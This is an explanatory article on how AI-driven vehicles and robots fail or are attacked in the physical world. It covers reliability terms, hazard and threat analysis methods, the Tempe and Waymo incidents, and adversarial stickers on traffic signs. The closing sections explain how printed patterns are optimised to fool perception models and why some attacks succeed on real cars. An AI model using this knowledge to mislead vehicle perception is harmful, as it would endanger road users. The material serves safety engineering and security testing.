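# Robustness of AI systems to physical attacks and accidents

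## What reliability, robustness and security mean for AI in the physical world

The robustness of an AI system in the physical world is how well it keeps performing when its inputs, surroundings or parts depart from normal, for example because of a dirty camera, a worn bearing, a power cut or sabotage. The subject covers driverless vehicles, robots and drones, which researchers call embodied AI, and also the chips and data centres that run models with no body. Most of the vocabulary comes from the older fields of reliability engineering, which developed around component failures, and security engineering, which deals with deliberate attacks. Neither field is a very good fit for machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples.

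A hypothetical company runs 100 driverless delivery vehicles in one city. Each vehicle works 10 hours and covers 100 miles every day of the year, so the fleet operates for 365,000 hours and covers 3.65 million miles a year. The company's failure figures below are also invented.

### One false reading, from sensor to street

Each vehicle senses the street through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A perception model, usually a neural network, turns the readings into a list of objects and their positions. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering angles and brake pressure, which the motors and brakes apply. An onboard computer runs all this software. A mobile network link connects the vehicle to the company's servers and to remote staff, who advise it when the software cannot resolve a situation on its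 own.

Suppose a wet steel shutter reflects a laser pulse at an odd angle, and the lidar registers a cluster of points on an empty road. The perception model reports an obstacle, the planner orders an emergency stop, and the vehicle brakes, leaving the van behind very little time to react. Every component after the lidar worked correctly on bad data. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the same path from an attacker firing a laser pulse at the sensor, through a phantom object, to emergency braking. They add that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. Braking also changes the vehicle's position and therefore what its sensors detect next, so an error can grow or disappear within a second.

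A stopped vehicle may now call remote staff for help, but they can make mistakes too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, was the first to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The vehicle sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Remote staff can also limit harm. After another Waymo vehicle struck a pupil, who reported minor injuries, the NTSB found that a remote agent called 911 and later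 directed the vehicle to the curb.

### Five properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability is the fraction of time it is ready to work. A delivery vehicle whose computer crashes about once an hour and restarts in two seconds is available 99.94 percent of the time, but it is too unreliable for the road, because at 25 miles an hour it travels about 70 feet during each restart without detecting what is in front of it.

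A vehicle can also be reliable without being robust. If its stated conditions are dry summer weather, it may run without fault for three summers and then drift out of its lane in the first snow.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a system can lack it when nothing inside has broken. If the map omits a new speed limit outside a school, a vehicle that follows the map perfectly is reliable and dangerous. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, make the general point: a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. Safety without reliability is easier to find. A vehicle with a flat battery in the depot endangers nobody and delivers nothing. (Standing still does not always help, though. As the same survey notes, a robot that is balancing or bearing a load can do harm by stopping at once.)

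*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, a system's state. A vehicle that accepts only properly signed software is secure in this sense, but it is not robust if it drives into a ditch in fog. A vehicle can also be robust without being secure, for example if it copes with rain, potholes and a failed camera but installs updates from anyone within radio range.

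Authors define these terms differently. Avižienis and colleagues confine robustness to faults that come from outside the system. Feng and colleagues include attacks in their definition of safety, and mention that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. There is a case for this, since a spoofed lidar is both a security incident and a collision risk. Separate terms are still useful for deciding what to test, because fog and a deliberate attacker call for quite different experiments.

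### Faults, errors and failures

The 2004 taxonomy also gives the standard account of how systems go wrong. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

A hairline crack in a vehicle's camera housing is a fault that stays dormant through the dry months. Rain activates it. Water blurs the image, and the perception model places the kerb half a metre too far to the right. That wrong position is an error. If the lidar places the kerb correctly and the software gives the lidar more weight, the error goes no further. If not, the vehicle mounts the pavement, which is a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, many errors never cause a failure, because redundancy in the system stops them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it.

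A component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it, so the chain repeats one level up. In Austin, the agent's "No" was a failure of the remote-assistance service and reached the vehicle as an external fault. An external fault usually needs an internal fault to affect the system, which the taxonomy calls a vulnerability. Examples are missing shielding around a circuit and a software flaw that an intruder exploits. On this reading, the vulnerability in Austin was a design that let one unchecked answer set the vehicle moving, though the investigators have not said so.

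Some failures trigger a warning, as when a camera goes dark and reports it, while others give no signal, as when a camera keeps sending the same frozen frame. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, even where the written specification says something else, and they concede that this makes some failures disputable. By their definition, a vehicle can comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification.

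### Random, systematic and malicious faults

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints and find 31 likely combinations. For most engineering decisions three kinds are enough.

Random faults come from physical processes such as wear, heat and radiation, which can affect one unit but not another. Systematic faults are design mistakes, such as a wrong line of code, a badly placed sensor or a gap in the training data. Malicious faults come from an attacker who looks for weak points. The same mechanism can be involved in different kinds of fault. For example, a memory chip can overheat because a fan wore out, which is a random fault, or because somebody heated it on purpose, which is a malicious one.

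*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts weaknesses by origin into external, internal and mixed. The external group includes changing surroundings and saboteurs, and the internal group includes worn parts and software bugs. This helps in deciding where to put a barrier, but it is a poor guide to which risks can be calculated, because each group mixes causes that have a stable frequency with causes that do not.

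### What a failure rate can describe

Let λ be the chance per hour that a working unit fails, and suppose that it never changes. In each short interval dt a fraction λ dt of the surviving units fails, so the surviving share R obeys dR/dt = −λR. Starting from R = 1, the solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

*Exponential*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the exponential model as the simplest lifetime model. The model assumes a constant failure rate λ, so the mean life is 1/λ. When a workshop replaces each failed unit with a new one, 1/λ is also the mean time between failures.

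Say each delivery vehicle carries one lidar and the workshop replaces 73 of them in a year.

- **Mean time between failures:** 365,000 hours ÷ 73 = 5,000 hours, so λ = 0.0002 per hour. Electronics engineers would write 200,000 FIT, one FIT being one failure in a billion device-hours.
- **Reliability:** the chance that a lidar lasts a ten-hour day is exp(−0.002), or 99.8 percent. The chance that it lasts a vehicle's full year of 3,650 hours is exp(−0.73), or 48 percent.
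- **Availability:** if each replacement costs 10 hours of service, the fraction of time in working order is 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 10), again 99.8 percent.

If units fail at a constant rate and their mean time to failure is 5,000 hours, only exp(−1), or about 37 percent, are still working at 5,000 hours. A system can also have high availability but low reliability. A vehicle whose computer crashes once an hour on average but restarts quickly is available most of the time, yet its chance of finishing a ten-hour day without a crash is exp(−10), or roughly 1 in 22,000.

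The constant failure rate is a strong assumption, since it implies that a working ten-year-old lidar is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. In an appendix on prediction methods, the US National Academies describe how a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, came to use a constant rate for every type of component, with curves fitted to match. The 1965 edition listed a single rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for all integrated circuits of one broad class. The assumption is often tolerable for electronics in mid-life, but it is wrong for bearings and connectors because they wear out.

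A failure rate describes random faults well because many similar units fail more or less independently, from causes that will be much the same next year. It is a poor measure of systematic faults. Suppose the perception model misreads one design of temporary roadworks sign every time, and each vehicle meets that sign once in 1,000 hours. The fleet will log 365 misreadings a year, but a rate calculated from them would be less reliable than it looks. If the city changes its sign supplier, the rate could drop to zero or rise tenfold without any change to the vehicles. The rate depends on both the model and the city, so it holds only while neither changes.

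Malicious faults lack even that much stability. Ten years without a successful attack mean only that nobody tried or that nobody found a method that works, and a method that works on one vehicle may work on the other 99 the same evening. For the same reason, no amount of test mileage can bound what an attacker might do. Petty vandalism is a partial exception, because enough unconnected people kick vehicles that last year's count predicts this year's.

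### Where a learned model departs from the assumptions

An engineer can specify what a brake must do at each pressure and then test it, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so training examples stand in for the specification. When a model misses a person in a mascot costume, it breaks no written rule, and people recognise the failure by its consequences. Writing a specification is even harder for more general models, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of possible behaviours for such models as too large to list or test exhaustively.

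The other departure is that every copy of a model makes the same mistake. Two identical computers protect a vehicle against the failure of one, provided their hardware fails independently. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical channels do not protect against a repeatable design fault, and that separately designed channels are needed for that. Two copies of a perception model share every blind spot, which makes them subject to common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

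Regulators already treat a flaw seen in one vehicle as a possible flaw in every vehicle with the same driving system. The US road-safety agency NHTSA opened its investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after a media report about one vehicle in Atlanta, but the investigation covered an estimated 2,000 vehicles with the same system. Two months later, according to the NTSB, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. An update can reach every copy of the system, just as a flaw does, but it has to correct the right fault. The trade outlet School Bus Fleet reports that incidents in Austin continued after the recall. In one of them, the January case, the vehicle stopped but then drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. That violation may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, even though it looked the same from outside, so Waymo could not have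 judged whether its update had worked from the number of violations alone.

A learned model's mistakes are also easy to confuse with random ones. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a blind spot causes failures at scattered times and places that are hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues saw the same problem in large conventional programs, and grouped hard-to-reproduce design faults with transient hardware faults because the two look alike from outside. A change in conditions can reveal the difference. The fleet loses a lidar about every five days and will almost certainly never lose 100 in one morning, but a model that was never trained on snow can fail in all 100 vehicles the first morning it snows.

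### Which layers research covers

Feng and colleagues divide an embodied system into four layers and score 24 earlier surveys on how fully each one treats them. Counting the surveys to which they give full marks produces this picture:

| Layer | Parts of a driverless vehicle | Earlier surveys with full coverage (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Sensors, steering, brakes, propulsion | 18 |
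| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, in-vehicle communication | 10 |
| Algorithm and decision | Localisation, perception, planning, control | 11 |
| Cloud, edge and data | Maps and models on servers, fleet data, updates | 3 |

The scores call for some caution because the surveys are a selection and the people who scored them were making the case for their own survey. They write that no earlier survey rigorously addresses all four layers, yet their table gives full marks on all four to one earlier survey, a Chinese survey of governance. Still, these problems don't easily explain the thin coverage of the bottom row, which includes the update channel through which one mistake can reach a whole fleet.

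Research on wear and breakage may still be separate from research on learned models, despite the full marks in the top row. Feng and colleagues exclude the mechanical reliability of robot hardware from their scope. Li and colleagues organise more than 500 papers by attack and defence, from perception up to agents with memory and tools, and list weaknesses in sensors and motors among the open problems. Yang and colleagues find mature foundations in control, mechanics and dependable computing, but comparatively little work on combining these with learned components.

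People are also hard to place in the layers. Feng and colleagues apply their four layers to a driverless vehicle and list remote diagnostics and software updates but no remote staff, so the agent in Michigan has no place in the scheme. Yang and colleagues include human intervention in their deployment layer, but warn that it offers little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

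## Finding what can go wrong through hazard and threat analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers start it before they build anything and repeat it when the system or its surroundings change. A threat analysis is the same kind of search, but for ways somebody could cause the harm deliberately. In both, engineers define the operating conditions, list the harms to prevent, trace their possible causes, rank those causes and write requirements to address them.

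### Operating conditions and harms

The delivery company might define the operating conditions as city streets at up to 30 miles an hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. The conditions also need to cover what other people do, including things they are not supposed to do, which is harder to specify than roads and weather. If the engineers assume that pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, nobody will ask later what the vehicle does when someone crosses elsewhere.

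To list harms, Leveson and Thomas (2018) separate losses from hazards in *STPA Handbook*. A loss is damage to something people value, such as a pedestrian's life. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it, such as a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian. Brake failure is a possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components at this early stage makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes.

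The four methods below for tracing those causes are each applied to the same event, in which one of the 100 vehicles fails to stop for a pedestrian crossing the road.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each component can fail and works out what each failure does to the vehicle. A camera can go dark, lose focus or keep sending the same frame. If that frame shows an empty road, the perception model will keep detecting an empty road even after somebody steps into it. This leads almost directly to the requirement that the computer check that each image is new.

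To rank the failure modes, engineers commonly give each one three scores from 1 to 10, for the severity of the effect, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. The product is the risk priority number. Suppose the company scores two failures like this:

- **Frozen camera image hides a pedestrian:** 9 × 3 × 4 = 108.
- **Jammed cargo door ends the day's deliveries:** 6 × 6 × 3 = 108.

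The two products are equal, but one failure can kill somebody and the other delays some parcels. The scores are only ranks. A severity of 6 isn't twice as bad as a 3 in any measurable sense, so multiplying it by another score has no fixed meaning. A slightly better check for frozen images would cut the first failure's detection score from 4 to 3 and its product to 81, and the company would then fix the door first. It is safer to sort by severity and use the other two scores only to order failures of similar severity.

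FMEA is good at finding dull, specific hardware problems that nobody would otherwise think about. It is weak at finding problems that involve several parts, because the engineer considers one part at a time. It also has to start from something failing. An engineer can list "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode of the perception model, but this only restates the harm and doesn't help predict which pedestrians the model will miss.

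### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree starts with the harm and works down to its causes. For example, the top event might be "vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian". The engineer draws an OR gate below it because any one of several events is enough to cause it: the sensors miss the pedestrian, the planner misjudges where the pedestrian is going, or the brakes do not respond. The sensor branch has an AND gate because the camera and the lidar must both miss the pedestrian for the sensors to fail.

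Say that each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. If each vehicle meets 30 crossing pedestrians a day, the fleet meets about 1.1 million a year, so both sensors would miss somebody about once a year. With the camera alone it would happen about 1,100 times. Independence is doing a lot of work here, and a shared cause such as heavy rain would make the true figure worse.

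The other branches matter just as much. Suppose the planner misjudges 1 pedestrian in 100,000 and the brakes fail once in 10 million attempts. Because these events are so rare, the engineer can add the probabilities of all the branches, which gives about 11 in a million. The planner accounts for nine-tenths of that. An engineer who forgot the planner would calculate 1.1 in a million, which is ten times too low, and would not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

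Fault trees are therefore good at showing where a backup helps and which branch contributes most to the probability of failure, provided the tree includes the important branches. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, bad interactions between components, and software errors. The handbook also objects to the probabilities, because software and people don't fail at random. The planner's figure of 1 in 100,000 has this weakness, as does any failure rate given for a systematic fault.

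### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. After listing losses and hazards, the engineer draws a control structure, a diagram that represents people and software in the same way, by what they command and what information they get back. In the delivery vehicle, the planner commands the brakes and receives a list of objects from the perception model. Remote staff are one level above the planner, where they send advice and receive video. The managers above them decide how many staff to employ.

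The engineer then takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

| Problem with the brake command | Example in the delivery fleet |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake with a pedestrian in its path |
| Given when it should not be | The planner brakes hard on an empty road with a van close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner brakes when it no longer has room to stop |
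| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, though they can be divided into subtypes such as braking too gently. Reversing the statement in a row gives a requirement, for example that the planner must keep braking until the pedestrian has left its path.

In the last step, the engineer asks why each unsafe command might occur, or why a correct command might have no effect. In one scenario, a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the perception model drops her from its list of objects, and the planner accelerates. In another, a remote agent sees video that is two seconds old and tells the vehicle that the road is clear. An FMEA would list no broken part in this second scenario, because the video link may be within its specification, the agent correctly described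 the picture on the screen, and the vehicle followed the advice.

The handbook claims that in all the comparisons its authors know of, STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. This is weaker support than an independent trial, because its authors developed and teach STPA, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details of the comparisons. The narrower claim, that STPA finds causes in which nothing has failed, is easier to accept because looking for them is part of the method.

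STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas also note that a control structure diagram does not usually show which components are physically close or how a fire would spread. An engineer working only from the diagram could miss that the camera and lidar cables run through the same bracket, where one knock would cut both.

### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

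ISO/SAE 21434 is the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. In its threat analysis and risk assessment, engineers identify the assets that need protecting, describe the damage an attacker could do, trace the attack paths, and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. For the fleet, the asset could be the perception software, and the damage could be a vehicle that does not stop for pedestrians. An attacker might reach the software through the update server or through a maintenance port on a parked vehicle.

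The impact rating covers safety, money, operations and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating comes from ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions, so security and safety engineers at least measure injuries on the same scale. Feasibility is harder to rate. The security standard offers three example methods, but *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that two of them rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as "very low", regardless of the vehicle's design.

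The simplest method considers only how the attacker gets in, so network access scores high and physical access very low. The second uses a formula from a general scoring system for software flaws. A physical attack can score at most 0.91 on this formula, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. In the standard's example risk table, even a severe impact then gets a risk value of only 2. An open maintenance port and a well-protected chip get the same rating. These results are hard to defend for vehicles that park on public streets with nobody inside.

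The third method adds up points for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and a higher total means a harder attack. Suppose an expert buys a spare onboard computer and needs up to six months to defeat its protection. The standard's example values give 17 points for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for specialised equipment and none for access or inside knowledge. The total of 27 means very low feasibility. After the expert publishes the method, a less skilled attacker might need a month to defeat an identical computer, for a total of 11 and a rating of high. If that attacker has to work unnoticed on a vehicle in service, difficult access adds 10 points and the rating drops to low. Breier and Hou scored four kinds of hardware attack this way, and one of them received all four possible ratings as the assumptions changed.

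Their remedy is to assume that a design does not resist an attack until there is evidence that it does, and to require a test only where the attack path matters enough. They also looked at ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four included an attack on an encryption calculation. The sample is small and limited to attacks selected for publication, but it suggests checking the maintenance port before considering specialised laboratory methods.

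A threat analysis covers only the attackers that the team imagines, and it does not look for accidents. Breier and Hou say that analysts easily forget the vehicle's owner. An owner has unlimited time to defeat a speed limiter, and can hurt other people by doing so. An owner's attack on their own vehicle seems out of scope because the standard rates harm to road users.

### How the safety standards divide the work

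ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D brings the strictest development rules. A driverless vehicle tends to rate badly on the last point because there is no driver to brake and only the pedestrian can get out of the way. However, a high level does not protect against attackers. Breier and Hou cite work in which researchers deliberately induced faults to disturb processors certified to level D.

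ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any malfunction. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the standard's subject as the performance limits of sensors and AI components, together with misuse by drivers. ISO 21448 applies if low sun dazzles a working camera, while ISO 26262 applies if the brake computer fails as a pedestrian steps out. Some functions need only ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), for example, leaves ISO 21448 out of its case study, a model that estimates battery charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

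The line between the two standards is less clear for a learned model, and where it falls depends largely on how well the company wrote its requirements. If the model fails to recognise people pushing bicycles, that looks like a malfunction if the company required it to recognise them, but a performance limit if nobody thought of them.

ISO/PAS 8800, a companion to the other two standards for vehicle functions that use AI, helps with those requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard recommends deriving the AI system's safety requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements on the vehicle function, a definition of the inputs the model will receive, and shortcomings found in operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift of attention from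 the code to the data and tools. For the fleet, a requirement might be to detect pedestrians at 50 metres, by day and night, on and off crossings, including people with bicycles or wheelchairs, and to miss no more than 1 in 1,000. The engineers would then check that the training and test data contain enough examples of each case.

Engineers have to derive the allowed error rate for an AI part, such as 1 in 1,000, from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that they have already done this, and argues that they have not for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. In principle, engineers can use a fault tree to calculate that if two sensors may both miss something at most 1 time in a million, each may miss it 1 time in 1,000. This holds only if the tree is complete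 and the misses are independent.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's own data:

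| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | System's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Saw no conflict with its path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | Predicted that she was stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
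| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in its lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles an hour.

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The designers had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from her movement only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

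The system did not brake in the last 1.2 seconds because Uber had designed it that way. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so when a situation called for braking harder than about 0.7 g, the system delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and let the operator react. After that second, it would brake to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

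Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

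The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that contributed, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would have found nothing. But the hazard was well known. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Operator training covered this, but Uber had not prepared its software for it. The first hazard an STPA of the braking command would identify is also that the planner does not brake when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

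The NTSB named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone streamed a video. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. But people are known to be bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, as the NTSB points out, so a design that relied mainly on a watchful operator for protection had left out that hazard too.

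### Faulty parts or mismatched parts

The Tempe crash seems to support a broader argument about embodied AI. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) claim that an important class of failures comes from mismatches across the whole system, and that neither model flaws nor traditional attacks on machinery can explain them. For example, a robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may interpret the instruction correctly but accelerate more than friction allows, so the glass slips. Small perception errors can also grow as they pass through planning and control, particularly when the planner receives no information about how uncertain the perception was.

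The last point closely fits the Tempe crash, in which the driving system kept changing its classification of what was in front of it for about four seconds and did not slow down in response. The crash is not evidence for or against the part of the argument about language, because Uber's system did not plan from spoken or written instructions.

Leveson and Thomas had made much the same case eight years earlier, about ordinary machines. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected the signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The *STPA Primer* calls such events component interaction accidents and describes them as increasingly common. The lander had no learned model, so this accident undercuts the contrast Ma and colleagues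 draw with traditional systems, where they say engineers can often ensure safety at the control layer. Learned models do seem to add a new source of mismatch, since they learn very little about friction and force from text.

The two groups also differ on the remedy. Leveson and Thomas blame the engineering process for producing bad requirements, which they think better analysis can find before anything is built. Ma and colleagues are less hopeful about checks made in advance, because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so they rely more on feedback while the robot is acting. The delivery company would probably need both. STPA can identify the requirement to slow down when the perception model keeps changing its output, but the vehicle has to detect when that happens while it is running.

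It is harder to say whether *many* embodied failures are mismatches. The experiments that Ma and colleagues collect show that such failures happen, but not how often. The same failure can also be classified in more than one way. One could say the glass slipped because of a mismatch between language and physics, or because the planner was defective and ignored friction. At Tempe, one could blame a perception model that never recognised a pedestrian, a prediction system that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, or a braking rule that relied on an operator who wasn't looking. A fair count would need a set of investigated accidents and a rule fixed in advance, for example that an accident counts as a mismatch only if every part met its written requirements. Tempe probably qualifies under that rule, but partly because Uber's requirements left out jaywalkers.

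## Testing perception against altered signs, objects and scenes

Researchers print patterns and put them in front of cameras to test how easily somebody could make a vehicle miss a stop sign. A hazard analysis can list a missed sign among the causes of a crash, but it does not show how easy it is to cause the miss. A physical adversarial example is a real object or marking designed to make a perception model give a wrong output. The camera records it correctly, so this problem differs from false signals sent to a sensor.

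### Why a printed pattern can mislead a vision model

A camera image of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million numbers. The model uses them to compute a score for each object that might be in the image, and training adjusts the model until the scores are right on the training images. Training does much less to control the scores for pictures that nobody would ever take. Somebody who can calculate how each pixel affects the "stop sign" score can therefore lower that score by changing many pixels slightly. Each change has almost no effect on its own, but the effects of a hundred thousand changes add up. A person looking at the same sign still recognises its shape, colour and letters.

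An attacker finds the nudges by optimisation, which means changing the pattern slightly, checking the model's output and repeating. A pattern tuned to a single image often stops working once it is on paper, because the camera then sees it at another angle, size and brightness. As Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) recount in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, this led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a realistic threat. Athalye and colleagues got around the problem with a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. It chooses the printed change δ that minimises

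E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ], averaged over views t drawn from a range T.

Here x is the picture of the object, t is one random change of angle, distance or lighting, f is the model, and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. L measures how far the model's output is from y. A further condition limits the visible change, though a pattern usually has to be fairly bold to work when printed and seen from a distance.

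The formula also shows two limits on the attack. The attacker prepares the pattern only for the views in T, so it may fail in rain or under a low sun if T leaves those conditions out. The attacker also needs f, the vehicle's own model. Attackers without access to it use a publicly available model instead, and the resulting pattern sometimes works on the vehicle too. A company testing its own vehicles has f, so it can test them against stronger attacks than most attackers could make.

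Early experiments showed that alterations designed to fool an image classifier could also work in the physical world. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. Eykholt and colleagues then put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign, and Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. These experiments tested image classifiers alone, but in 2019 Morgulis and colleagues reported fooling the sign reader of a production car in drive-by tests.

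### Thirty attacks on commercial vehicles

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the most informative test of commercially available vehicles. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 that read traffic signs with a camera and show them to the driver. Two of the models recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, giving five functions to test. The researchers took three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and prepared each one using two public detectors, which made 30 combinations across the five functions.

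Researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the vehicle did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same vehicle, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successes used a method that had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in its own paper. The method with the best published rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every vehicle, although its paper had reported success against a commercial one.

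These results are favorable for three of the vehicles and unfavorable for the fourth, but they are limited evidence. Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack never works, because an attack that succeeded on 63 percent of passes would still fail all three in about one of every 20 sets of three passes. None of the original attack code was public, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt it, and one of their versions performed noticeably better than the original did on the same model.

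They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of five brands. They tested one model each from four of these brands, and the estimate assumes that every model a brand sells behaves like the one tested. The tests used ordinary cars that display signs to a driver, and a driverless vehicle may use its sign reader quite differently.

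### How sign memory changes the odds

Part of the gap between the papers' results and the vehicles' behavior probably arises because some vehicles are designed to keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, which earlier researchers had not considered. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each vehicle, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four vehicles behaved every time as if the sign were still there.

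With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the vehicle could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose a vehicle has 10 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If a sticker fools the detector 90 percent of the time at each chance, the sign stays hidden for the whole pass with probability

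0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

If the detector accepts a false sign only 10 percent of the time at each chance, the false sign appears at some point with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

So the attack that looks nine times stronger in a frame-by-frame test is the less successful of the two on the road.

The light, the angle and the print change little from one half-second to the next, so real moments are not independent. In the extreme case, all 10 moments have the same outcome, and the memory makes no difference. A more realistic case lies between that extreme and full independence. Suppose the sticker works at every moment in low sun but at only 80 percent of moments in shade, and half the passes happen in each. The average is still 90 percent, but the sign now stays hidden in 55 percent of passes. The table gives the equivalent for a false sign that the detector accepts at 20 percent of moments in one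 kind of light and never in the other.

| How the 10 moments are related | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Light differs between passes | 55% | 45% |
| All go the same way | 90% | 10% |

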